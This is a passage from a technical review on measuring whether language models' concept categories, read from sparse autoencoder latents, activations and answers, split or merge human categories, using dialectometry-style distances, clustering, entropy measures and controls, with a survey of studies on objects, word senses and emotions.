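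There is no map to check a model's groups of items against, and the human categories can't serve as one, because a researcher who picked the settings that best matched those categories would be bound to find a good match. Molinari and colleagues had an independent standard, the companies' share returns. In one version of their test, they chose for each year the cut whose groups had the most strongly correlated returns over the previous five years. For animals, a possible standard is how often the model gives the same answer about two animals across a large set of questions.

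### Building the table

Trained linguists sorted the answers for the French dialect atlas into types by hand. Goebl (2010), in *Dialectometry and quantitative mapping*, describes the resulting table of 641 places and 1,687 columns, with about 20,000 types in all. With a model, the dictionary does the sorting, so the researcher only has to record which latents are active.

Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and recorded the latents active on the word itself. If a word had several tokens, they pooled the latents from all of them. This can make long words look unusual. If each token activates 50 latents, a three-token word can have up to 150, and its distance from a one-token word would then be at least 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. Gooskens and Heeringa divided by word length to address a similar problem in pronunciations. Here, a researcher could use only the last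 token of each word, or check whether the final groups differ in tokens per word.

A single sentence is also a poor sample of the latents a noun activates. In a second experiment, Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which latents stayed active on the noun. Although a yellow shovel is still a shovel, the noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its latents, and more adjectives removed more of them.

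Absorption probably explains only part of this, because the losses were similar in Matryoshka dictionaries, which reduce absorption. Some dictionaries also activate a fixed number of latents, so when a new one activates, an old one has to drop out. In the main model, many lost latents had been detectable in earlier layers, and about 80% of these were close to zero on the noun instead of strongly negative. A table that records latents only as on or off can therefore show a small change in a latent's value as a missing entry.

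It is safer to put every item into the same 20 or so sentences and record how often each latent is active. A latent counts as present for an item if it is active in, say, at least half of that item's sentences.

### Choosing a distance

Séguy's measure, the share of columns on which two places differ, works badly here because nearly all latents are off for any given item. Two items with four active latents each, three of them shared, would differ in only two columns. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents, their distance would be about 0.0001. The Jaccard distance avoids this by ignoring latents that are off for both. If A and B are the sets of latents active on two items, it is

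$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For the same two items, three of the five latents active on either are shared, so the distance is 0.40. The next table shows what happens if a dictionary replaces the shared latent for gardens with two latents, while the model stays the same:

| Latents for gardens | Robin | Sparrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | bird, small, garden, red | bird, small, garden, brown | 0.40 |
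| two, one for lawns and one for hedges | bird, small, lawn, red | bird, small, hedge, brown | 0.67 |
| two near-duplicates | bird, small, garden 1, garden 2, red | bird, small, garden 1, garden 2, brown | 0.33 |

Splitting increases the distance between the robin and the sparrow, while duplication reduces it. If every latent split in the same way, all the distances would rise and the groups might stay the same. But dictionaries split some features much more than others. Suppose a hen shares two of its four latents, "bird" and "small", with the robin. Their distance is 0.67 both before and after the garden latent splits, so the robin is closer to the sparrow than to the hen before the split, and equally close to both afterward.

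Dialectologists face this problem when they sort survey answers. American fieldworkers asked what the weather is doing when the sun comes out after rain, and recorded "clearing up", "fairing off" and forty other answers. Nerbonne and Kleiweg discuss whether to count forms such as "fair off" and "fairs off" as one answer or two. Counting them separately increases the measured linguistic distance between places that use the same expression in different forms.

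Near-duplicates are easy to look for because they are active on the same inputs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) applies the Jaccard measure to pairs of latents in dictionaries for two image models. About 1,700 latents in one dictionary and 700 in the other had an overlap above 0.5 with their closest sibling in a hierarchy. These latents may be redundant, but the measure doesn't distinguish true duplicates from closely related concepts.

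The two halves of a split latent are rarely active together, so measuring overlap won't find them, but their directions are often similar. One can therefore compare the vectors that the dictionary reconstructs for each item. If all the latents in the example have a value of 1 and directions at right angles, the robin and sparrow vectors have a cosine similarity of 3/4, which gives a distance of 0.25. If the lawn and hedge latents have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the similarity after the split is (1 + 1 + 0.9)/4, so the distance rises only to 0.275. This resembles weighted edit distance, in which replacing one sound with a similar one adds little to the distance.

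Bolik and colleagues also measured distances directly between the model's activations, without a dictionary. These distances are a useful baseline because they don't depend on width or L0. But they can be dominated by a few strong directions, and they don't show which properties two items share.

Goebl's weighting gives more weight to sharing something rare. To apply it to latents, one could weight each shared latent by 1 − n/N, where n is the number of items on which it is active and N is the total number of items. Each latent active on only one of the two items being compared counts as 1. In a list of 100 items, the robin and the sparrow might share a latent for nouns that is active on all 100, one for animals that is active on 40, and one for birds that is active on 12. The noun latent gets a weight of 0, so it no longer makes the two birds seem alike. The other two get 0.60 and 0.88,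 which add up to 1.48. With two unshared latents, the distance is 1 − 1.48/(1.48 + 2), or 0.57.

This weighting needs more care here than in dialectology. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. Latents that almost never reappeared in other runs were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable latents. Weighting rare latents more heavily could therefore group animals by the letters in their names. A researcher should calculate the distance with and without the weighting, and treat a group that appears only with it as doubtful.

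### Grouping and resampling

The next step is to cluster the items. The choice of algorithm may matter as much for models as it does for dialects. Shani and colleagues clustered the items by the models' input embeddings and found an average agreement with the human categories of about 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bolik and colleagues used the same items and measure but got between 0.06 and 0.12. The first study used k-means, which builds groups around average positions, and the second used k-medoids, which builds them around actual items. The studies also tested different sets of models, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap, but relying on a single algorithm is clearly risky.

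Both studies set the number of groups to the number of human categories. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) chooses the number from the data instead. It groups examples by the internal connections that matter most for the model's answers, and tries every number of groups from 2 to 20. For each number, it compares the tightness of the groups with that of groups in artificial data spread evenly over the same range. A number is a better choice if its groups are clearly tighter than those in the artificial data. The paper also found that Jaccard distances gave better-separated groups than two common alternatives, although the Jaccard distances used on-or-off data and the alternatives used the raw values.

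A cluster tree keeps every level, so it is better suited to questions of granularity. To see which branches are stable, the researcher can randomly resample the latents many times, as dialectologists do with words, and rebuild the tree each time. The researcher also needs to resample the sentences, since they affect which latents are active.

The amount of data again limits how fine a division one can justify. Nerbonne, Prokić and colleagues report in *Some Further Dialectometrical Steps* that about 30 words per place are enough for consistent edit distances in Dutch, but same-or-different comparisons typically need 100 or more. Latents that are either on or off give same-or-different data. Suppose two items have 10 active latents each, 5 of them shared. If one shared latent narrowly fails to activate on one item, the distance rises from 0.67 to 0.73. With 100 latents each and 50 shared,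 the same failure changes the distance by less than 0.01. Very sparse dictionaries therefore give noisier distances, and more sentences help only if they activate different latents.

### Measuring splitting and merging separately

Suppose people sort eight animals into four birds (robin, sparrow, hen and turkey), two fish (cod and tuna) and two mammals (whale and dolphin). A model has one group of garden birds, one of farm birds and one of sea animals. Counting the animals that fall into each combination gives this table:

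| | Garden birds | Farm birds | Sea animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mammals | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If a row has more than one filled cell, the model splits that human category across several groups. A column with more than one filled cell represents a model group that merges human categories.

Entropy puts numbers on this. The entropy of a partition is the same as the granularity score that Shani and colleagues use, and it is 1.5 bits for both partitions here. The two also have three groups each, so neither measure shows any difference between them. Conditional entropy does. It measures how uncertain one remains about an item's group in one partition after learning its group in the other. If U is the human partition and V the model's, n is the number of items, and n_uv is the number in both human group u and model group v, then

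$$\text{splitting}=H(V\mid U)=-\sum_{u,v}\frac{n_{uv}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{uv}}{n_u}$$

$$\text{merging}=H(U\mid V)=-\sum_{u,v}\frac{n_{uv}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{uv}}{n_v}$$

If we know an animal is a bird, we still need 1 bit to tell which of the model's two bird groups it is in. If we know it is a fish or a mammal, we need no more information to identify its group. Half of the animals are birds, so splitting averages 0.5 bits per animal. If we instead know an animal is in the model's sea group, it could be a fish or a mammal, and we need 1 bit to tell which. Half of the animals are in that group, so merging also averages 0.5 bits per animal.

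Splitting minus merging always equals the model's entropy minus the human entropy. Comparing the granularity of the two partitions therefore shows only the net difference between the two errors, which cancel in this case. Splitting is zero only if each human category lies within a single model group, and merging is zero only if each model group lies within a single human category.

Adjusted mutual information (AMI) combines both directions into one score. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one partition gives about the other, which is the human entropy minus merging, or 1 bit here. It has a flaw as a score, because putting every animal in a group of its own gives the maximum of 1.5 bits without any real agreement. AMI subtracts the average value E that would result from assigning the items to groups of the same sizes at random:

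$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E}{\max\big(H(U),H(V)\big)-E}$$

For the eight animals, E is 0.529 bits, so AMI is 0.471/0.971, or about 0.49. With every animal in its own group, E is also 1.5 bits and AMI is 0.

The score by itself doesn't show what kind of mismatch there is. Suppose the model's groups come from a tree in which each pair of similar animals joins at a height of 0.2, the four sea animals join at 0.5, the four birds at 0.7, and everything at 0.9. Cutting the tree at different heights gives:

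| Cut | Groups | Entropy | Splitting | Merging | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | garden birds / farm birds / fish / mammals | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | garden birds / farm birds / sea animals | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | birds / sea animals | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The first cut only splits human categories and the last only merges them, but both have an AMI of 0.59. A researcher who changed a setting and saw the same score could miss that the mismatch had changed entirely from splitting to merging.

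All three human categories are branches of the tree, but no single cut produces all three, because the fish join the mammals before the two groups of birds join each other. The model's granularity is uneven, but its categories don't cut across the human ones. If it had grouped robins with bats, "bird" might not have been a branch at any height. Looking for a branch that matches each human category can distinguish uneven granularity from categories that cut across each other, but looking at a single cut can't.

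This is also why using the human number of groups is a poor way to study granularity. If two partitions have the same number of groups and one refines the other, they are identical. Any mismatch therefore includes both splitting and merging, even if the model's tree is simply finer or coarser. The studies by Shani and Bolik can show how well a fixed number of groups matches human categories, but not whether the model's concepts would form more or fewer groups than humans use.

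### Repeating the comparison over widths, L0 values and seeds

Bolik and colleagues ran their comparison on six public dictionaries for each size of Google's Gemma 3. These are the highest AMI scores across layers for three of the sizes, where "270M" means 270 million parameters:

| Latents | Target L0 | 270M | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 10–20 | 0.398 | 0.376 | 0.385 |
| 16,000 | 30–60 | 0.379 | 0.397 | 0.275 |
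| 16,000 | 60–150 | 0.421 | 0.461 | 0.439 |
| 262,000 | 10–20 | 0.419 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| 262,000 | 30–60 | 0.431 | 0.365 | 0.271 |
| 262,000 | 60–150 | 0.463 | 0.409 | 0.444 |
| no dictionary | | 0.471 | 0.441 | 0.397 |

For the 27B model, the dictionaries with the highest L0 matched human categories better than the raw activations did, while the sparser ones matched them worse, so a study with only one dictionary could have reached either conclusion. Across all five Gemma 3 models in the study, dictionaries in the highest L0 range matched human categories better than those in the lowest at both widths. Widening the dictionary had no consistent effect. Part of the advantage of a high L0 may be that distances are less noisy when more latents are active.

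The middle L0 range looks particularly bad for the 27B model, but Google released those dictionaries for only a few layers. The best of a few scores tends to be lower than the best of many, so those rows aren't comparable with the others. All the scores are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best layer after seeing how well each one matched the human categories. Picking the layer using half of the categories and reporting the score for the other half would avoid this.

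A full grid would record splitting and merging separately in every cell, at several cuts, and repeat each cell with different seeds. The public dictionaries in this study don't include repeated seeds, though the seed can greatly affect which latents a dictionary learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents between runs. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none.

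Comparing groups of items partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to match the latents of one dictionary with those of another. Switching off the unstable latents does little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, but dropping them from the comparison discards information that averaging the distances over seeds keeps. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs span similar regions of activation space, even though the individual latents differ. They may be different descriptions of the same thing, like two ways of dividing a dialect continuum.

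A full grid of four widths, three L0 values and five seeds requires 60 dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each dictionary. At that rate, the full grid would take 30 days on one processor. Someone with less time could use public dictionaries for the grid and retrain only a few cells with new seeds.

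### Random dictionaries as a control

A dictionary with random parts can produce latents that seem meaningful, so comparing a trained dictionary with one helps test whether a result depends on what the dictionary learned. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds. The first fixes its decoder directions at random values and trains the rest. The second fixes its encoder directions at random values, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The third trains its decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

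In one test, the researchers copied some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. Dictionaries whose decoder directions could move only slightly scored 0.73, fully trained ones scored 0.72, and those with either decoder or encoder directions completely fixed scored about 0.6. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

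The control is to run the whole comparison on these dictionaries, with the same width and L0 as the trained one. If they match the human categories as well as the trained dictionary does, the agreement comes from the activations and not from the learned latents. This is quite possible, because items with similar activations tend to activate the same latents even if the directions are random. The result would still be evidence about the model, but it wouldn't support treating the particular latents as categories. If only the trained dictionary separates garden birds from farm birds, the split depends on the dictionary's training, either because training found a real feature or because the sparsity penalty favoured the split.

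A separate control replaces the model with an untrained copy. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries for randomly initialised models still produced latents with plausible descriptions. An untrained model has learned nothing about animals, but it can still group "catfish" with "swordfish" if the two words share a token. Any agreement with human categories that also appears in the untrained model probably comes from spelling.

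### Finding out whether a merge is in the model

Dictionaries can miss most of the features they are meant to recover. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, with an average of 20 present at a time. Three of four dictionary designs explained 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common. The fourth recovered 43%. If a real dictionary misses rare features in the same way, it could merge whales with fish because it has no latent for what distinguishes them.

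A linear probe can test whether a model distinguishes fish from mammals. The researcher trains the probe to separate the two groups using the model's activations, then tests it on cod, tuna, whales and dolphins, which were not in the training set. The test animals need to be new because activations in the smallest Gemma 3 model have 640 numbers, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate eight items into any two groups. Training a second probe on randomly assigned labels shows how well such a classifier does by chance on new animals.

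Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence, because the model may never use the information that the probe finds. Behavioural tests help here. One can ask the model whether whales breathe air or lay eggs, and see whether it treats whales like cod or like dogs. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| Probe separates new fish and mammals | Answers treat them differently | Most likely explanation |
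|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the dictionary merged them and the model didn't |
| yes | no | the information is present, but the model doesn't use it for these questions |
| no | yes | the distinction is in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read |
| no | no | the model merges them, at least for these questions |

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has a category, because the model could have memorised that whales are mammals. Questions about less familiar consequences of the category are more useful, such as whether a newly discovered species of whale would have a placenta.

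Probes are less helpful for testing whether a model splits a category in two. Garden birds and farm birds differ in many ways, so a probe will probably separate them whether or not the model treats them as two categories. A better test is to set the activations that distinguish the two groups to their average value and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the split may exist in the activations without affecting what the model does.

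### How common errors show up

Because the errors respond differently to changes in the settings, the grid and the controls can often identify them:

| Error | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| The dictionary splits common items too finely | splitting keeps rising with width, especially for animals that text mentions often, while distances between activations stay the same |
| Absorption | one animal sits outside its group at low L0 and rejoins it at higher L0, and a probe puts it inside |
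| Missing latents for rare items | rare animals form a mixed group that breaks up in wider dictionaries |
| Grouping by spelling | members share letters or have a similar number of tokens, and an untrained model gives the same group |
| Dividing a continuum | borders move between seeds, but neighbouring items stay close together |
| Choosing settings by the human categories | agreement falls on categories that played no part in the choice |
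| Unclear reference categories | mismatches are concentrated on items that people also classify inconsistently |

Several errors can affect the same item. The word "shoebill" is rare in text and may take several tokens, so either could explain why it ends up far from other birds. Adding a rarely mentioned bird with a short name, such as the emu, and a frequently mentioned animal whose name takes several tokens would help separate the two explanations.

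## What comparisons of models with people have found

Researchers have compared models with people on everyday objects, word senses, emotions and abstract ideas. Some looked at a model's embeddings or activations, others at its answers, and others at the latents of a dictionary. This choice often affects whether a model's categories look finer or coarser than people's.

### Everyday objects

Shani and colleagues' average agreement (AMI) of 0.45 for everyday objects came from the input embeddings of more than 40 models. The items belong to 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. When the researchers also grouped them by the activations in each later layer, agreement rose to about 0.55 in the models' best layers. Larger models did no better in English. BERT-large, a small model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times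 its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as many modern models did in their best layers. Separating furniture from birds therefore seems to require little more than knowing which words appear in similar contexts.

These scores are weak evidence about granularity, because the researchers always set the number of groups equal to the number of human categories. The human categories are also lists that psychologists drew up for their experiments. The psychologists didn't ask people to sort all 1,049 items, so there is no score for agreement between two people to compare with 0.55.

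The fixed number of groups also limits what the study can show about learning. In saved copies of one model, OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. A model might learn broad categories first and divide them later, but the study can't detect this because it uses the same number of groups at every step.

The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, and checked whether typical members such as robins scored higher than unusual ones such as penguins. The correlation between these similarity scores and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the input embeddings.

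Asking a model directly gives a different result. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings matched people's at 0.60 to 0.64. The two results come from different models, but both could hold for a single model. The similarity between the vectors for "penguin" and "bird" reflects everything the words have in common, including the contexts they appear in, and a model can represent the fact that penguins are unusual birds without encoding it in the distance between those vectors.

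### Do models compress more than people?

Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a set of groups by adding its granularity in bits to its distortion, which is the average squared distance between an item's embedding **e**ᵢ and the centre of its group, **ē**_c:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert\mathbf{e}_i-\bar{\mathbf{e}}_c\rVert^2$$

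A lower score is better. With β set to 1, the models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested.

The test favours the models, because it measures distortion in the model's own embedding space and the groups come from k-means, an algorithm that looks for the groups with the lowest distortion in that space. Suppose a model places four animals on a plane, with the first coordinate for how they move and the second for whether they are birds or mammals. The robin is at (0, 0), the bat at (0, 1), the penguin at (2, 0) and the seal at (2, 1):

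| Groups | Bits | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin / bat, seal (human) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| robin, bat / penguin, seal (k-means) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The human categories score worse because this model puts more distance between flyers and swimmers than between birds and mammals. If the distances came from people who placed birds and mammals 2 apart and flyers and swimmers 1 apart, the two totals would swap. The two partitions are equally compressed, since each has two groups of two.

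With the number of groups fixed, human categories can score better than an ideal k-means result only if their sizes are more uneven, which lowers the number of bits. The test therefore mostly confirms that human categories differ from the clusters in a model's embeddings, which an agreement of 0.55 had already shown. Zaslavsky and colleagues, who studied colour names, measured accuracy by which colours people tend to confuse and found that human categories were highly efficient. A fairer test of everyday objects would score both the human categories and one model's clusters in a space that produced neither, such as distances derived from people's similarity judgments.

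### Which level models use to name things

In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether models prefer the basic level, as people do when they say "chair" instead of "furniture" or "kitchen chair". They showed 28,250 photographs from 565 categories to two models that accept images and text, and asked each to describe the main subject "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic name in 60% of its answers and Molmo 7B-D in 52%.

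Sawyer and colleagues treat any rate above 50% as a human-like preference, which is a low threshold given that the adults in the 1976 experiments used the basic name nearly 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the photographs are less tidy than pictures made for an experiment. One image labelled "banana" shows a child in front of what seems to be a banana tree. Also, only the expected word counts as correct. When that word is "airplane", the answers "jet" and "vehicle" count as misses, just as a plain mistake does, so the figures don't show whether the models' other answers were finer or coarser.

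When the researchers told the models to answer as experts, the rates fell to 54% and 49%. Birdwatchers similarly say "robin" instead of "bird". But the prompt also made the models name their profession first, and answers were limited to 30 tokens, so some may have ended before naming the object.

Below the basic level, models can produce names for categories that don't exist. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 everyday things, such as types of dog, and gave the same task to eight models. The researchers then searched for the models' answers in a large collection of Italian text. The collection contained 82% of the answers from the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, but only about half of those from Mistral 7B. Many of the missing answers followed the form of a real name. For example, the Llama model listed "white Scotch fir" after "red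 fir" and "Douglas fir", and a thirteen-armed candelabrum after a five-armed one.

Averaged over the models, the share of attested answers was highest for foods, at 85%, and lowest for plants, at 52%. The number of common types that people listed was also highest for foods and lowest for plants. A long list of types is therefore poor evidence that a model divides plants more finely than people do. A better test would be to ask the model what distinguishes two of the types and check whether it gives the same answer each time.

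### Hierarchies of concepts

People categorize things at several levels at once, and models seem to as well. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each step up a hierarchy, such as from a country to its region, they fitted a linear map from the activation for the narrower item to the later activation for the broader one. Inverting the map gave a direction for each broad category, such as "part of Asia". They tested the maps on branches of each hierarchy that were left out of the fitting, for instance on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents.

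In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-matching direction identified the correct broader category 75% of the time. Randomly shuffling the correct answers lowered this rate to below 2% in every model. Subtracting one category's direction and adding another's, for example to move Paris from France to Germany, changed the model's preferred answer 56% of the time.

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, directions in the model's activations identified the right category 80% of the time but changed the model's answer only 12% of the time. A level of the hierarchy can therefore be readable from the activations even if these directions barely affect the model's answers.

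Sakata and colleagues also checked whether an edit at one level carries over to the others. After an edit moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia. Across all the edits meant to move a place to another continent in Llama 3.1 8B, the continent changed in 63% of cases but the country in only 30%. Since the continent often changed when the country didn't, the model can't be working out the continent from the new country alone. The broad and narrow levels seem to be partly separate, which suggests that the model has no single level of granularity.

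These hierarchies came from human databases, and the study kept only relations that the models got right in a multiple-choice quiz. So it tests how models represent human categories they can already identify, and it can't reveal categories of their own. It still found some mismatches. The directions in Llama 3.1 8B correctly placed dolphins among cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but also among fish instead of mammals.

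The concept hierarchies found with dictionaries are shallower. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* trained six kinds of dictionary on the activations of three vision models. It linked a specific latent to a general one if the general one was usually active when the specific one was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels, and just one kind of dictionary regularly produced deeper ones.

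That dictionary had a general latent for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below those. It also placed angels among the birds, probably because they have wings and feathers. Another latent, for "pool", covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The underlying model, CLIP, learned from images paired with captions, so these were probably grouped because they share an English word. Both groups mix human categories, since people don't think of an angel as a kind of bird or of billiards as a kind of water.

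The shallowness probably comes from the dictionaries. The differences between kinds of dictionary were similar in all three image models, and Dorrell's result shows that an ordinary dictionary tends to exclude nested latents. The two-level design by Muchane and colleagues built in a hierarchy but didn't solve the problem, because the supposedly specific latents were usually no more specific than their parents. The tests measured specificity by how similar a latent's images were to one another, not by asking people.

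### Word senses

WordNet often divides a word's senses more finely than readers do, so it is a useful test of whether models can make fine human distinctions. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models a word in a sentence and asked them to choose among its WordNet senses.

Part of the apparent mismatch in earlier tests came from errors in the answer key. A panel of models flagged doubtful items, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently. Their majority decisions changed 211 answers and removed 56 items that had no right answer. On the corrected test, the best model chose the right word sense 95.6% of the time.

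The difficult items are more informative about granularity. The three lexicographers often disagreed on them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.537, where 1 is perfect. On these fine-grained senses, a top model agreed with the experts significantly less than they agreed with one another. Philippov and colleagues then merged related senses into broader ones, using four lists of broader senses. Under three of the four, the model's agreement with the experts was statistically equivalent to the experts' agreement with one another.

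Merging senses can only raise plain accuracy, because it turns some wrong answers into right ones and never the reverse. But it also raises the experts' agreement, so the gap between model and experts might not have closed. It did close, which suggests that the model's additional disagreements are mostly about shades of meaning within a broad sense, such as a bank as a company and a bank as a building, and less often about the difference between a bank and a riverbank.

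The models chose from a list of definitions that lexicographers had written, so the results show whether models can apply someone else's distinctions, not whether their own senses are coarser. A model that would never separate the two senses of "bank" by itself could still pick the right definition when given both.

### Emotions

Two studies of emotions seem to contradict each other. One found that models separate emotions more sharply than people do, and the other found that models group them into a few broad categories.

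The first, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), compares eight models with 72 people on 270 scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each prompt describes a situation and names the emotion felt in it. The person or model answers 17 questions about the situation, such as how pleasant it was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The 17 answers are the coordinates of a point for that scenario, and the points for each emotion form a cloud.

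The models' ratings for each emotion clustered more tightly than people's, and the clusters for different emotions were further apart. A simple classifier identifying the emotion from the ratings scored 0.26 on people's answers and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models', where 1 is perfect. For each emotion, ratings from different models also matched one another more closely than ratings from random groups of people did.

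Some of this difference could come from comparing a single model with a group. On average, fewer than four people rated each scenario, and different people rated different ones. If one person finds guilt exhausting and another doesn't, their ratings will scatter the group's points for guilt even if each has a clear and consistent idea of it. *Too Categorical to be Human* reports that its results hold after controls for sampling noise, and that people's differences are systematic. But systematic differences would also scatter the group's points. Comparing models with individuals would settle this, though each participant rated only 30 scenarios, about two per emotion.

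The second study, *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026), used 36,308 Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. It asked seven models to identify the emotion in each comment and grouped the comments by the models' activations. Unlike the earlier study of everyday objects, which shares an author with this one, it tried every number of groups from 2 to 35.

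In all seven models, the comments separated most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Between 13 and 17 groups were enough to get within 5% of the best match to the 28 labels. Iyer and colleagues call this overcompression, but neither result shows that the finer categories are missing.

Their measure of separation is the silhouette, the score 1 − a/b that Kessler used for Irish villages, where a is an item's average distance to its own group and b to the nearest other one. Suppose that fear and nervousness form two tight clusters 1 unit apart, joy and love form two more, and about 10 units separate the two pairs. If items in the same cluster are 0.3 apart on average, then:

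| Number of groups | a | b | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | about 10 | 0.93 |

The silhouette score is highest for two groups even though there are four distinct clusters. It identifies the level of a hierarchy with the widest gap between groups, which isn't necessarily the finest level with real clusters.

The number of groups needed to match the labels is also hard to interpret, because 12,823 of the comments are neutral and only 39 express grief, so merging grief with sadness would hardly affect the score. The activations still contained the finer information, since linear classifiers could predict the 28 labels far better than chance, with scores of 0.36 to 0.40.

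Iyer and colleagues note that when the creators of the Reddit dataset clustered human annotations, they also found positive and negative groups. Annotators agreed relatively little on the label "nervousness", which the models often grouped with fear. The models' strongest grouping is therefore coarser than the dataset's list of labels, but perhaps no coarser than the grouping in people's judgments.

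The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. In the first, the prompt named the emotion, so the ratings show how a model describes guilt when told the topic is guilt. In the second, the model had to identify the emotion from a short comment. A model could represent guilt and sadness as distinct concepts but still fail to identify which one a comment expresses. The first study gives some support for this. When its prompts left out the emotion's name, the models misidentified the intended emotion 47% of the time, although their ratings still separated the emotions more sharply than people's did.

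"Compression" also means different things in the two studies. In the first, examples of one emotion are more alike for the models than for people. In the second, different emotions fall into the same group. Only the second kind is merging, because the first can happen without changing the number of categories. To test the explanation properly, researchers could give the 270 scenarios to open models without naming the emotions, group them by activations as well as by ratings, and ask people to rate the same unnamed scenarios.

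### Abstract and disputed concepts

The form of the question can matter even more for abstract concepts. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types, such as emotions and word associations, and compared the mix of types for each noun with the mix people had given. The correlation was at most 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did.

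When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked for ratings of 751 nouns on fixed scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level. Grouping nouns by the associations a model lists could therefore produce quite different categories from grouping them by its ratings.

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of models merging two categories that people distinguish. The researchers took 100 sentences of each kind of text, averaged each sentence's activations, and divided the distance between two kinds by the distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation. The ratio for computer science and Shakespeare was 1.41 in one model and 1.49 in another, but for hateful and other tweets it was 1.01 in both.

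All the tweets were about the 2020 US election, while the other pairs differed in subject. Ponde and colleagues chose a single source so that differences in style wouldn't affect the result. But with the subject held constant, the remaining variation between tweets can easily hide a difference in hatefulness. The gaps between weekdays were similarly hard to see until Gupta and colleagues removed the effect of the surrounding text. People also disagree about what counts as hate speech, and a low ratio doesn't show that the models are less able than people to recognise it.

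### Where models look finer, coarser or equal

| Domain | Measured in | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | embeddings and activations | broad match, but granularity untested |
| Everyday objects | dictionaries | similar match, which varies with L0 |
| Objects in photographs | answers | often the basic level, other answers unclear |
| Types of plants and foods | answers | apparently finer, but some types are invented |
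| Places and organisms | activations | several human levels at once |
| Objects in images | dictionaries | few levels, with some groups that cross human lines |
| Word senses | answers | weaker than experts on fine senses, usually equal on broad ones |
| Named emotions | answers | same categories, with sharper differences |
| Emotions in comments | activations | coarser than the labels, unclear against people |
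| Hate speech | activations | apparently merged, but the test is weak |

Signs that models' categories are coarser than people's come mainly from distances between activations, where a few large differences can hide smaller ones. Models' answers suggest categories closer to people's level of detail, or finer, but most of those tests supplied the human categories in the question. The comparisons lack a test in which people and models sort the same items into as many groups as they like. Such a test could show whether a model separates penguins from robins more often than people do, without the model being told that both are birds or how many groups to make.

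## Judging whether a mismatch matters for an AI's goals

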